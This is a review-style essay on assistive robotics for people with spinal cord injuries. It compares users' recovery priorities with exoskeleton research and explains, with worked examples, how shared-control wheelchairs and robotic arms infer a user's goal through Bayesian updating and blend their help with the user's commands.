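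Simpson and colleagues reviewed 24 surveys with a total of 5,262 respondents. The same few functions came up repeatedly, but for people with paraplegia, none of walking, sexual function, or bladder and bowel control clearly ranked first. The order depended partly on what the researchers asked. In a 1976 survey that offered only a few options, 51.9% of people with paraplegia put the use of their legs first. In another survey, which asked only about mobility, walking ranked first. None of the 24 surveys asked about fatigue, though it is common after these injuries. Respondents were choosing from a list of possible goals that someone else had drawn up, as a robot does when it guesses what its user wants.

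Samejima, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) report the newest survey, from Japan, in *Gaps in recovery priorities*. They asked 103 people with spinal cord injuries to pick their top three from 14 functions. People with tetraplegia most often chose arm and hand function, and people with paraplegia most often chose bladder function. Standing or walking ranked high in both groups. The results were similar in *Functional recovery priorities and community rehabilitation service preferences*, a survey of people of Chinese ethnicity. Respondents with paraplegia gave bladder and bowel control a median rank of 2 and walking a median rank of 3. Respondents with tetraplegia ranked walking fourth, behind the arms and hands, the trunk, and the bladder and bowel. Sexual function ranked much lower in both surveys than in Anderson's, which Samejima and colleagues attribute partly to a reluctance in Japan to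 talk about sex.

Many people with spinal cord injuries also want a cure. Faleiros, Braga and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying people with spinal cord injuries in Brazil to ascertain research priorities*, asked 618 people what they wanted researchers to study. The most common answer was stem cells, at 23%, and only 7% mentioned technology. Partway through, the team added a question about everyday difficulties. Of the 141 people who answered it, 70.9% named "accessibility/locomotion" and 68.8% named their bladder. The first category covers both paralysed legs and streets without ramps, so it is equally good evidence of a need for exoskeletons and for dropped kerbs.

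Walking is a high priority in almost all of these surveys, so researchers who work on it are pursuing something users want. But it is one of several priorities, and people with tetraplegia usually want the use of their hands back first. By 2012, according to Simpson and colleagues, research had concentrated on movement and on preventing bladder complications, while bowel management and sexual function needed more work. Sales don't seem to follow the rankings either. Hundreds of rehabilitation centres have one of Wandercraft's walking exoskeletons, whereas there may be only about a thousand Jaco arms in the world. These figures measure different things, and many exoskeleton users have paraplegia or have had a stroke, but if sales matched the priorities of people with tetraplegia, there would probably be more arms in use.

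### What professionals think their patients want

Samejima and colleagues also surveyed 85 healthcare professionals about what they assumed people with spinal cord injuries would prioritise. The professionals overestimated the importance of blood pressure control, mental health, and arm and hand function. They underestimated the importance of bladder, bowel and sexual function, skin problems and temperature regulation. The two groups did not differ significantly on standing and walking, so clinicians who think walking matters a great deal to their patients may be about right.

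The comparison is somewhat unfair to the professionals. Most were physiotherapists or occupational therapists in acute or inpatient care, where a patient's blood pressure often drops on sitting or standing up, and they may have pictured someone newly injured. The people they were guessing about had lived with their injuries for an average of 23 years. *Implementing Lived Experience Workshops in Regional Areas of British Columbia* compares the topics that interested 44 people from the spinal cord injury community with those that interested 102 clinicians. Bowel and bladder management, sexual health and pressure injuries were all in the community's top seven of 14 topics but in the clinicians' bottom four. This looks worse for the clinicians, but a nurse with twenty years' experience of bladder care may want to learn about something else.

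### People who do want to stand and walk

Telling someone who wants to walk that they should want a ramp instead would also be paternalistic. Half of the 14 trainees interviewed for *Acceptability of Overground Wearable Powered Exoskeletons for People with Spinal Cord Injury* had hoped an exoskeleton would help them walk again. One of them, in Quebec City, wanted to take a lot of steps "to give myself every chance."

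Others want something that walking or standing makes possible. In *Perspectives of people with spinal cord injury learning to walk*, Manns, Hurd and Yang (2019) interviewed 11 people before and after twelve weeks of training with the ReWalk exoskeleton. The participants valued doing ordinary things like everyone else, such as looking people in the eye or walking outside. The 28 experienced users in *Users with spinal cord injury experience of robotic Locomotor exoskeletons* also liked being at eye level with friends and family, and some reported better bowel and bladder function.

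People can want to walk and still be doing well. In *Device-Training for Individuals with Thoracic and Lumbar Spinal Cord Injury*, trainees' scores for mental quality of life were above the population norm before they started. This is some evidence against the suspicion that people who seek out an exoskeleton haven't come to terms with being disabled, but the trainees were self-selected, so their scores don't tell us much about anyone else.

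Health is another motive. *A survey of stakeholder perspectives on exoskeleton technology*, which covered 354 wheelchair users and 127 professionals, found that health benefits were the highest-rated reason for using or recommending an exoskeleton. Someone who ranks bladder control first may therefore still want to walk in order to improve it. That plan works only if the exoskeleton improves bladder function.

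### From user needs to a list of requirements

Engineers often ask users what they need. *User-Centered Design and Development of the Modular TWIN Lower Limb Exoskeleton* describes how the team that built TWIN, an Italian exoskeleton, ran a questionnaire and three focus groups in 2014, asking about home life, work, school, hobbies and sport. The team's partner was the prosthetics centre of Italy's national insurer for accidents at work, so a payer was involved from early on. The team then turned the answers into requirements for the exoskeleton. Users could therefore influence the machine's features, but they could not choose a different kind of help, such as a more accessible bathroom at work.

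Other studies consult users even later in the process. *A qualitative study to elicit user requirements for lower limb wearable exoskeletons* (Herrera-Valenzuela, Díaz-Peña and colleagues, 2023) sought requirements for a device whose type and purpose are already in the title. Respondents to the survey of wheelchair users and professionals rated a low risk of falls, comfort, ease of putting the device on and taking it off, and purchase price as very important. Engineers need this information to build a good exoskeleton, but it can't show whether the respondents would have chosen to spend the money on an exoskeleton at all.

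### What the trial counts as success

Since 1988, US law has defined assistive technology by whether it increases, maintains or improves a disabled person's functional capabilities. Many exoskeleton trials measure function directly. In *Mobility Skills With Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Persons With SCI*, Hong, Gorman and colleagues (2020) used three standard tests: walking ten metres, walking for six minutes, and standing up to walk a short distance and return. These are reasonable tests of whether the machine works, but someone who wanted to talk to friends at eye level could fail all three and still be satisfied.

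Researchers have measured quality of life less carefully. *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health conditions* found twelve studies that assessed it, but only five used validated scales. Results are mixed. *Actively Controlled Exoskeletons Show Improved Function and Neuroplasticity Compared to Passive Control* reports significant improvements with three exoskeletons, while *Knowledge Gaps in Biophysical Changes After Powered Robotic Exoskeleton Walking* describes a ten-person study in which the ReWalk fell short of users' expectations.

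The most informative trial did not use walking as its main measure. Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024), in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, randomly assigned 161 veterans either to continue with their wheelchairs alone or to also have a ReWalk exoskeleton at home for four months, to use as they liked. The primary outcomes were mental health and a combined score for bladder problems, bowel problems and pain, which are close to what people with spinal cord injuries say they care about. The exoskeleton made no detectable difference to either outcome. Mental health improved by the target amount in 15.4% of the exoskeleton group and 16.9% of the wheelchair group, and the combined score improved by its target amount in 12.8% and 13.3%, respectively.

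The veterans hardly used the exoskeletons, so the trial is better evidence about owning one than about walking in one regularly. Only 45 of the 78 people in the exoskeleton group finished, partly because of the pandemic, though the results were similar among those who did. Even so, the exoskeleton users and their companions were more likely than the wheelchair group to report an overall improvement. The veterans and their companions knew whether the veteran had an exoskeleton, so hope may have influenced their answers. But people can also apply their own standard when asked about overall change, so their answers may reflect something that the researchers' chosen outcomes missed. The bladder and bowel results are still discouraging for anyone who wants an exoskeleton mainly to improve those functions.

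### Who may have one, and on what terms

Spungen and colleagues screened 424 veterans and excluded 210. The most common reason was low bone density (64 people). Others had too much spasticity or too little range of motion, failed a basic skills test, or weighed too much. Fifteen had no companion available, which depends on their households rather than their bodies. The FDA requires a companion, so a wearer who wants to stand at the kitchen counter has to find someone who is free at that time. Spungen and colleagues concluded that for people to use the devices more, manufacturers need to make them safe with less supervision.

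Insurers add their own criteria. Medicare, for example, pays for a powered wheelchair only if the person needs it inside the home, even if their main aim is to get to the shops. Insurers may also refuse a request because of the device itself, as when New York's Medicaid programme called Devin Hamilton's robotic arm experimental. These criteria also influence what people say they want. If Ruth wants a robotic arm so that she can pour wine for her friends, her therapist will probably write that she needs help with drinking.

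By the time someone puts on an exoskeleton, these earlier decisions have left them only a few choices, mainly when to stand, walk and sit. The wearer of an Eve can stop in the middle of the living room, but the FDA has not cleared it for climbing the step into a friend's house. The exoskeleton may serve the wearer's goals rather badly even if it never overrides a command.

### Disability dongles and technoableism

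The disabled designer Liz Jackson coined "disability dongle" for a high-tech tool that reflects non-disabled people's mistaken assumptions and fails to meet disabled people's needs. The philosopher Ashley Shew, who is also disabled, uses "technoableism" for the assumption that disability is a problem for technology to fix. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a robot built on that assumption can be paternalistic in its conception, before it does anything.

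Their example of a dongle is the stair-climbing wheelchair, which they call impressive but impractical. It leaves the stairs in place, so wheelchair users who don't have one still can't get up them. This is a strong argument against a city buying such chairs to avoid installing lifts, but a much weaker one against an individual buying one. Someone whose landlord refuses to put in a lift, or whose sister lives up a flight of steps, can campaign for better buildings and still want to get upstairs in the meantime. If the chair works well enough for that person, it meets a real need and isn't a dongle for them.

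One term can also apply without the other. Technoableism concerns the designer's assumptions, and an engineer who pities wheelchair users might still build something they love. A dongle by definition fails its users, which one has to find out by asking them. The experienced users in the focus groups found exoskeletons useful in therapy but impractical for daily life, and disliked being unable to use them safely on their own. Current exoskeletons therefore look a lot like dongles as a replacement for the wheelchair, though they may be worth having for some people as exercise equipment or as a way to stand up at a party.

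### What disabled people ask for when the question is open

Saille and colleagues ran workshops in which people with various physical impairments imagined a "useful robot" through group philosophy discussions, Lego models and design exercises. *Emerging technologies for assistive robotics* (Alboul, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2023) summarises the 31 themes that resulted. Help with physical tasks scored highest, with 16. Monitoring the user, helping with sensory difficulties and responding to voice commands each scored 7. Relieving the user of the work of managing things scored 6, and having users co-create the robot scored 5.

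The interest in monitoring is surprising because María strongly disliked the idea of a robot that reported to her son. It doesn't undermine her objection, though, since a robot that watches over someone at their own request is quite different from one sent by a relative. The result suggests that designers shouldn't assume disabled people will always put privacy first.

Alboul and colleagues present these wishes in an editorial, where they also argue that robots are "best employed in supporting the professional role of the human." This view differs from the workshops' starting point, but it fits some of what engineers have built. Carnevale describes simple telepresence robots, such as the Giraff, as supporting caregivers. A camera on wheels that lets a nurse or a daughter look in remotely is cheaper to make than an arm that can do laundry, and the nurse or daughter may be the one who asks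 for it. An editorial and a few products are weak evidence that development in general follows caregivers' needs. Those needs also don't always conflict with the user's, since Ruth benefits too if her aide avoids a back injury. The conflict arises when developers describe a caregiver's tool as something the disabled person wanted.

### Risk, feasibility and token participation

Clinicians can fairly reply that they know about dangers that users may not. One veteran in the exoskeleton group had a stress fracture in the foot, probably an old fracture recurring, which the researchers attributed to the walking. Someone with fragile bones and no feeling in their legs may not notice such an injury, so a clinician has good reason to order a bone scan and explain the result. But the scan can't show how much the person values standing up, and it isn't a reason to put bladder problems low on the list.

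Engineers can also reasonably reply that they can only build what is feasible. Motors can move a leg but can't restore bladder control, so roboticists would work on limbs even if they had read every survey. That is a good reason for a robotics laboratory to build exoskeletons, but not for a health service to spend money on them, since a health service can also pay for catheters, nurses and ramps.

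The usual remedy is to involve disabled people in design. Ienca, Kressig and colleagues (2017), in *Proactive Ethical Design for Neuroengineering, Assistive and Rehabilitation Technologies*, argue that this shifts power in the research process, because users take part in decisions at every stage instead of adapting to a finished product. They admit that ethical design is still sporadic in some fields, including technology for disabled older people, and that developers often think ethical assessment causes delays. Participation can also be token. If a team consults users only after choosing the device, the users may improve the straps and the battery while lending their approval to a goal they never discussed.

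Involving users earlier helps, though someone still sets the limits. *Research priorities to enhance life for people with spinal cord injury* describes a Swedish project in which people with injuries, relatives, professionals and personal care assistants chose research questions together. They sent in 431 suggestions, and the organisers set aside 128 as out of scope. After two rounds of selection, 23 people agreed on a top ten, led by questions about specialist care and rehabilitation. This is far more open than asking what an exoskeleton should weigh, but because professionals and relatives also took part, the list may not match what people with injuries would have chosen by themselves.

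Savage and Curran (2023) describe a robotics project that disabled people co-produced. The project began with questions about what robots could do in daily activities and moved towards disability identity and rights, including who controls a robot's design and purpose. This shift shows that the participants could change the project's question. In *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*, Zhu, Wen and Williams recommend that researchers justify their claims about what a community values by listening closely to it, and map who holds power over whom. Before the first workshop, a team planning an exoskeleton can also ask whether it would build something else, or nothing, if the participants said they didn't want one. If the grant rules that out, the team should at least tell the participants.

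## How a robot infers a goal from a person's inputs

Funders, engineers and insurers have already settled what Ruth's wheelchair and robotic arm are for, but she still decides whether she wants the cup or the kettle. The robot could ask her, but answering takes effort. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that many goals lie on a continuum, such as where on a table to put something down or how large a bite of food to cut, and that people can't specify these precisely. Many systems therefore rely on goal inference, which means estimating the goal from the person's inputs and the situation.

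Inferring a goal from the user's inputs only partly keeps other people's goals out of the robot. The calculation also needs a list of possible goals and a starting probability for each, and the user rarely supplies either.

### From a push on the joystick to a probability

The usual method relies on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It goes as follows.

1. Someone gives the robot a goal set, which is the list of goals it will consider.
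2. Each goal gets a prior, its probability before the user has done anything.
3. A user model specifies how probable each input would be if the user had a particular goal. This probability is the goal's likelihood.
4. When an input arrives, the robot multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total for all the goals so that the results add up to one.
5. The results are the robot's belief, which serves as the prior for the next input.

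People don't steer perfectly, so the user model has to allow for mistakes. Javdani and colleagues use a maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a series of inputs falls exponentially with its cost:

probability of the inputs, given the goal ∝ exp(−cost of the inputs for that goal)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The cost might be time or distance. Under this model, people mostly take low-cost routes to their goals, sometimes slightly wasteful ones, and almost never very wasteful ones. A route whose cost is two units higher than another's is about 7.4 times less probable. Javdani and colleagues credit Ziebart with showing that this exponential form follows from minimizing the worst-case prediction error.

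A robot can infer a person's goal by comparing how much of a detour the route so far would be for each possible destination. Suppose a wheelchair has travelled 3 metres. The kitchen was 4.5 metres away at the start and is now 2 metres away, so this route to the kitchen includes a detour of half a metre. The bathroom was 5 metres away and is now 4, so the detour is 2 metres. If each metre costs one unit, likelihood falls exponentially with cost, and the two rooms started with equal priors, the kitchen is now about 4.5 times as probable as the bathroom.

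Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a simpler model that considers only direction. For each goal, the robot works out the motion it would make to get there and compares this with the user's joystick input. The comparison gives a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Then:

likelihood of the input, given the goal ∝ exp[β × (similarity + 1)]

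The number β sets how strongly each input affects the robot's belief about the person's goal. At β = 0, each input is equally likely under every goal, so the belief never changes. Adding 1 to the similarity doesn't change the belief either, because it multiplies every goal's likelihood by the same factor. The formula is close to the maximum-entropy model with a penalty for steering in the wrong direction.

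### Ruth and the three doors

Suppose Ruth's wheelchair can help her steer, and she is in a hallway with doors to the kitchen, the bathroom and the garden. She wants to go to the kitchen and pushes the joystick roughly towards it. The three doors have equal priors, and β is 2.

| Door | Alignment with her push | exp[2 × (alignment + 1)] | Belief after one push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 44.7 | 0.64 |
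| Bathroom | 0.5 | 20.1 | 0.29 |
| Garden | −0.2 | 5.0 | 0.07 |

The figures in the third column add up to about 69.7, and 44.7 is 64% of that. A second, identical push raises the robot's belief that the kitchen is the goal to 0.82.

Now suppose one of Ruth's aides, who worries about accidents, set up the chair with a prior of 0.8 on the bathroom and 0.1 on each of the other doors. Ruth makes the same pushes.

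| Pushes | Belief in the kitchen, equal priors | Belief in the kitchen, aide's priors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Fu and colleagues' robotic arm starts to help once it gives one goal a probability above 0.8. Under that rule, Ruth's chair would start to help her after two pushes if it began with equal priors, and after five if it began with the aide's. With the aide's priors, the chair would still give the bathroom a probability of 0.76 after her first push, so a chair with a threshold below that would start helping her into the wrong room.

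A strong prior could save Ruth some effort if she goes to the bathroom at seven every morning. But the same 0.8 could come from her habit or from the aide's worry, and the calculation would be the same either way. Equal priors aren't quite neutral either, because they depend on how the goals are listed. If the list had the fridge, sink and stove as separate goals, along with the bathroom and the garden, the kitchen would start with three-fifths of the probability.

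Ruth can overcome any prior except zero with enough pushes, but a goal missing from the list effectively has a prior of zero. Suppose she lives upstairs, with a balcony instead of a garden, and whoever set up the chair listed only the kitchen and the bathroom. When she heads for the balcony, her push has an alignment of 0.9 with the kitchen, which lies in roughly the same direction, and 0.2 with the bathroom. One push raises the robot's probability for the kitchen to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another, so the robot's belief can't show that both are wrong, and further pushes towards the balcony keep raising the probability of the kitchen.

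Priors and goal sets therefore let other people's goals influence a robot that is meant to follow its user's. Ruth can overcome a bad prior with extra pushes, but a missing goal is worse because the robot's help works against her and more input doesn't fix it. The chair would behave the same way whether the balcony was left out of the goal set to keep her away from the railing, which would be paternalism, or because nobody thought she would want to sit outside, which would be an oversight.

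### Earlier ways of guessing

Many early shared-control systems treated whatever was nearest the robot's hand as the user's goal. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) calls this approach "amnesic" because it ignores everything except the present moment. In the paper's tests, it seldom chose a wrong goal, but it often chose none until the movement was nearly over, when help was no longer much use. A later approach used the whole path so far, as in the example of the 3-metre journey, and chose a goal sooner.

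Jain and Argall's own method updates its belief at every step and can combine several kinds of evidence. One version used only the distance to each goal, while another also compared the user's joystick input with the motion the robot would have chosen. Both started with equal probabilities for all goals and assumed that the user and the robot knew the same list of goals. Confidence was the highest probability minus the second-highest, and the arm gave no help if this difference was below 0.3. Ruth's first push in the hallway, with a difference of 0.35, would be just enough for the arm to help.

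To see how hard it is to infer a goal from movement, Jain and Argall asked 12 non-disabled people to watch a robotic arm replay 30 movements that an expert had made with a joystick. Each scene had two to four possible targets, and the observers could name one, change their answer or say that they weren't sure. The observers found this difficult. The version of the method that used joystick input was right more of the time than they were, but they tended to admit uncertainty instead of guessing wrongly. Jain and Argall sensibly conclude that a robot should track its uncertainty, since help towards the wrong goal is usually worse than no help.

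*Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) describes a larger study of 24 people without motor impairments and six people with them. Of those six, four had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Three of them used a joystick and three used sip-and-puff, which is a very small sample for each device. Both disabled and non-disabled participants finished tasks faster and switched modes less often with the robot's help.

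### Language models that propose the goals

Jain and Argall could assume a known list of goals because they had chosen the objects on the table. Nobody could write such a list in advance for Ruth's kitchen, where a sponge might be going to a plate, the sink or the bin, and where the likely goals change as soon as she opens the oven. Some recent systems use a language model to propose the list while the robot is in use.

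*Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that takes both images and text. From the camera's view, the model lists plausible pairs of an action and an object, leaving out any that make no sense, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty. A second model picks one pair based on how the user has been moving the robot. The system makes this choice several times in parallel and suggests the action only if enough answers agree. The user presses a key to accept or refuse the suggestion. If the user accepts, the robot performs the whole action by itself.

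The advantage is common sense about which objects go together. If someone is moving a jar of pasta, the cooking pot is a better guess for its destination than a laptop, even if the laptop is closer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a method that relied on distance predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it.

Thirteen able-bodied people tried CASPER on tasks such as shelving objects and getting through doors. They succeeded in 88.9% of tasks with CASPER, 76.4% with no help, and 45.0% with the distance-only version of Jain and Argall's method. They did considerably worse with the distance-only version than with no help, which supports Jain and Argall's warning about wrong help. The implications for Bayesian inference in general are less clear. The distance-only version ignored the direction of the user's input, although the fuller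 version did about as well when Liu and colleagues tested both on recorded movements. Many of the tasks also depended on knowing what objects are for, which neither version could take into account.

Fu and colleagues combine a language model with Bayes' rule in a particle filter. A particle filter estimates something hidden by keeping a set of guesses, weighting each by how well it fits the evidence, and adding new guesses over time. Here each guess, or particle, is a goal such as "open the oven".

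The system first turns the camera image into a written description of the scene. The language model proposes goals many times in parallel, and the system groups the proposals that mean the same thing. It stops collecting proposals once it estimates at least a 95% chance that another one would fall into an existing group. The estimate is one minus the share of proposals that have come up only once, so a batch of 20 with one such proposal exactly meets the threshold. The system then drops the goals proposed only once and gives each remaining goal a prior probability proportional to how often the model proposed it.

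From there, the user's joystick inputs change the belief through the cosine formula. Each goal's probability is capped at 0.95 to prevent overconfidence. Once the belief in one goal exceeds 0.8, the arm adds help with a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for the user's input. The user alone opens and closes the gripper. If the user's input points away from every goal on the list (all the similarities are below zero), the arm selects no goal and returns full control to the user. The language model uses this information when it proposes the next list. It also proposes new goals as the scene changes. For example, opening the oven may add "put food in the oven".

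This is an improvement on a fixed list, and handing control back is the right response when no goal fits. But the test for a poor fit is quite lenient. Ruth's push towards the balcony had an alignment of 0.9 with the kitchen, well above zero, so the system would have treated the kitchen as a good explanation and started to help her towards it. The help would have been weak, and she could easily have overpowered it. The language model might also have added the balcony to its next list if the camera could see the balcony door.

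Unusual goals remain a problem, because the priors now reflect what a language model most often proposes, which is probably close to what people most often do. Fu and colleagues mention putting a sponge in the microwave as a valid but unlikely goal. Some people do this to disinfect a damp sponge. If the model proposes this goal only once, the system drops it. Disabled people may well have more unusual goals than most, since they often have to find their own ways to use objects that nobody designed for them. Although a language model's guesses about the average kitchen aren't Ruth's own goals, they are still a better starting point than one aide's worries.

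Some goals can't appear on CASPER's list because it describes every intention as an action and an object. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't yet support precise paths or styles of movement. Its list could include "pick up the cup" but not "pick up the cup from the left, slowly, because of the hot pan."

### What happened when people used them

Fu and colleagues tested their method with 12 people from their campus, whose average age was 22. Each participant used a joystick to do tabletop tasks in four ways: with no help, with the new method, with CASPER, and with SAPS, which blends the user's input with actions from a pretrained robot-control model. When using SAPS, participants stated their goal aloud, so the system didn't have to infer it.

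The systems had relevant skills or training in advance in two of the three scenes. In those scenes, the new method succeeded more often and took less total time than CASPER or SAPS, and it identified the user's goal more accurately than CASPER. No system had any preparation for the third scene. Participants repeated its tasks three times with the new method, which learned from their corrections. By the end they always succeeded, compared with roughly 67% of the time with SAPS. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SAPS because participants had more practice with the new method, and some of the improvement may have come from their own learning.

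The new method made little difference to success or total time compared with using the joystick alone, but it reduced the time people spent working the joystick, which could matter a great deal to someone who tires quickly. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it, and the other preferred no help.

Eight of the 12 participants ranked SAPS last, even though it was the only system that users told their goal. Participants said it "often resisted their inputs". Giving a robot the right goal is evidently not enough if its way of reaching that goal differs from the user's.

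Participants in the later trial complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", whereas those in Liu and colleagues' study had been more satisfied with it than with any alternative. Each team's method performed best in its own trial, so an independent comparison would be useful. The teams used different language models, GPT-4o in Liu and colleagues' study and GPT-OSS-120B in the later trial, and newer models would probably reduce the number of wrong predictions in either system.

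Neither trial shows how well these systems would work for the people who need them most. Liu and colleagues call a study with disabled users a necessary next step. Sip-and-puff would be a particularly hard test for the cosine formula because its single axis gives the robot much less information about where the person wants to go.

### Tremors, spasms and misread puffs

A user model that suits people with steady hands can infer the wrong goal for someone whose hands shake. Suppose Ruth is back in the hallway, the three goals have equal priors, and a spasm throws the joystick towards the garden, with an alignment of 0.9 for the garden, 0.4 for the bathroom and −0.2 for the kitchen. That one input raises the belief in the garden to 0.68. Javdani and colleagues' system runs 50 times a second, so a spasm lasting a fifth of a second would produce ten readings. If the robot treated each reading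 as fresh evidence, its belief in the garden would rise almost to 1. Fu and colleagues average the inputs over one second, and Jain and Argall over two. Averaging reduces the effect of a spasm, but it also makes the robot slower to detect a deliberate turn.

Another remedy is to lower β, so that each input counts for less. Jain fitted β to each person using a practice task, and found that the robot inferred people's goals significantly better with their own value than with other people's. But a lower β means that a person must make more inputs before the robot can infer the goal, and people with the least reliable movements would have to make the most. If Ruth's β were 0.5 instead of 2, her chair would need eight pushes towards the kitchen instead of two before the probability it assigned to that goal passed 0.8.

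Jain also found that the disabled participants' goals were sometimes harder to infer from the joystick than from sip-and-puff, although the joystick carries more information. Jain suggests that limited finger movement or hand tremor may have made their joystick signals noisier. Only three of them used the joystick, so this may be chance, but a richer input may not always give a clearer signal.

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, address the errors more directly. They observe that most systems assume the person meant whatever the device measures, and they separate the two. In their study of 10 people, they prompted each participant to make a particular sip or puff and recorded what the device registered. They also tested how well each participant knew which sip or puff did what. They used the results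 to model each participant's errors.

The correction uses Bayes' rule again. In an invented example, 30% of a user's soft puffs register as hard, and 90% of their hard puffs do. The device registers a hard puff in a situation where the user is four times as likely to intend a soft one. Multiplying the probability of each intention by the chance that it registers as hard gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for a soft puff and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a hard one. The probability that the user meant a soft puff is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 57%. Gopinath and colleagues' system steps in only when the remaining uncertainty is below a set limit, and otherwise passes the input through unchanged.

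Participants then steered a simulated robot along set paths. Correcting suspected errors made them faster and more successful and reduced their workload. Blocking suspected errors made them slower than having no help. One likely reason is that two wrong mode switches in a row can happen to reach the right mode, whereas blocking both leaves the user in the original mode.

Any departure from the paths was a mistake because the experimenters had fixed them, but a departure at home might be intentional. If Ruth turns aside on her way to the kitchen to look out of the window, her input fits no efficient route, and a system that corrected it would carry her past the window. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which concerns robot navigation, describes a similar trade-off in which relying heavily on the controller reduces noise but "risks suppressing genuine changes in the user's intent." The trade-off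 is sharpest for people with severe impairments, because a robot that assumes a higher error rate can treat more of their real choices as errors.

### Changes of mind

Ruth might also set off for the kitchen and then decide she needs the bathroom. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal stays fixed, so in their method every earlier push towards the kitchen counts against the bathroom. After ten pushes towards the kitchen, Ruth would need ten equally clear pushes towards the bathroom just to make the two equally probable. In Jain's study, the older method that considered the whole path failed to recover when people changed their goal.

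Jain and Argall address this by assuming, before each update, a 10% chance that the user has switched to another goal. In the three-door example, the belief in the kitchen then levels off at about 0.95 instead of rising towards 1. If Ruth changes her mind after ten pushes, the bathroom overtakes the kitchen on her third push towards it. The assumption only slightly lowers the early belief in the kitchen, which is 0.80 instead of 0.82 after her first two pushes towards it. Jain found that changes of goal made inference less accurate for every method, but the version that used the person's inputs as well as distance generally handled them best.

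The 10% is another assumption that someone else makes about the user, but it is fairly benign because it only allows for her changing her mind.

### When the robot counts its own motion as evidence

Once a robot starts to help, the user's inputs only partly determine its path. If Ruth's robotic arm has inferred that she wants the cup, it moves towards the cup. A method that infers the goal from the path then treats this movement as evidence that she wants the cup, and so provides more help in that direction. Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback, because the robot's own movement raises the probability it assigns to goals it already considers likely. The probability assigned to the cup might keep rising even if Ruth took her hand off the joystick.

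They infer the goal only from what the user does, which removes most of the problem. But in their system, keeping the hand close to an object still raises that object's probability, even if the robot brought the hand there. Jain and Argall's distance measure has the same weakness whenever the robot is helping.

Counting only the user's inputs as evidence of the goal also works best if people steer as though the robot weren't helping, as Javdani and colleagues assume. But users react to what the robot does. If the arm drifts left towards the kettle, Ruth may push right to keep it on course for the cup, and the robot may infer that she wants the toaster on the far right. If she stops pushing because she is tired or wants to see where the arm is going, the robot gets no new evidence that its guess is wrong.

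Ruth also can't see what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users therefore keep steering after the robot has identified the right goal, which wastes their effort. When the robot has identified the wrong goal, they can't tell until the arm is clearly off course, and then they have to steer a lot to bring it back. In Ruth's kitchen, the arm might be over the hot pan by then.

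## How a robot chooses its help and lets the user correct it

Suppose Ruth's robotic arm estimates a 60% chance that she wants the cup and a 40% chance that she wants the kettle. It still has to choose where to move, or wait. Usually, the robot adds its own command to hers. It could instead choose the motion that is best on average across both goals, or ignore goals and try to widen the range of things she can do. The method matters most when the robot's guess is wrong, because it determines how hard she must push to correct the arm, though she also has to notice the mistake in time.

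### Adding two commands together

Blending adds the user's command and the robot's command, each with a weight:

a = α·robot + (1 − α)·user

Here α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1, and a is the resulting motion. Suppose Ruth pushes the joystick right while the robot's command is to go left at full speed.

| Robot's share (α) | Result if Ruth pushes fully | Result if she pushes half as hard |
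|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 right | 0.35 right |
| 0.28 | 0.44 right | 0.08 right |
| 0.6 | 0.2 left | 0.4 left |
| 0.74 | 0.48 left | 0.61 left |

At α = 0.1, the weight Fu and colleagues give the robot, Ruth can easily override it. At 0.6, the arm moves left however hard she pushes. A full push overrides the robot whenever α is below one half, but a half-strength push does so only when α is below one third. Someone with weak hands therefore loses control at a lower α than someone with strong hands, unless the designer rescales the joystick so that each person's strongest push counts as a full one.

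Farhadi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which too little robot autonomy leaves the user with a lot of work, while too much can erode their sense of control (the feeling that they determine what the robot does). Many systems therefore raise α as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. In the user studies of BRACE, a system described in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), the robot's share was about 0.28 while the goal was ambiguous and about 0.74 once confidence had improved. This is sensible when the robot is right, but if it is confident and wrong, a share of 0.74 would outweigh even Ruth's hardest push. Her push should also lower the robot's confidence and so return control to her, though she may have to keep pushing for a while first.

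Javdani and colleagues point out two other problems with blending. Nobody checks the combined motion, so two good commands can produce a bad one. If Ruth steers to the left of a hot pan and the robot steers to the right of it, the averaged motion may go straight into the pan. Blending systems also tend to wait until they are confident about one goal before they help. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, the wait averaged 29.4 seconds.

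A robot can also combine the user's input with its own at the level of goals instead of motor commands. In *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021), 20 students drove a simulated wheelchair along a path marked on the floor. The system had no information about the path. One version blended motor commands and gave the driver's steering less weight when it looked unsafe. The other treated the joystick as pointing to a spot two metres away, shifted that spot clear of obstacles, and planned a route to it.

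The two versions did about equally well at an empty doorway. When two simulated pedestrians stood near the door, the first version effectively discarded the command to turn, and almost everyone failed to get through on the first try. The students had to reverse an average of 2.29 times with the first version and 0.12 times with the second. They still had to steer often, which would tire some disabled drivers. But the chair could protect the students from collisions without ignoring where they wanted to go, so a loss of control that seems necessary for safety may just result from where the designer put the blending.

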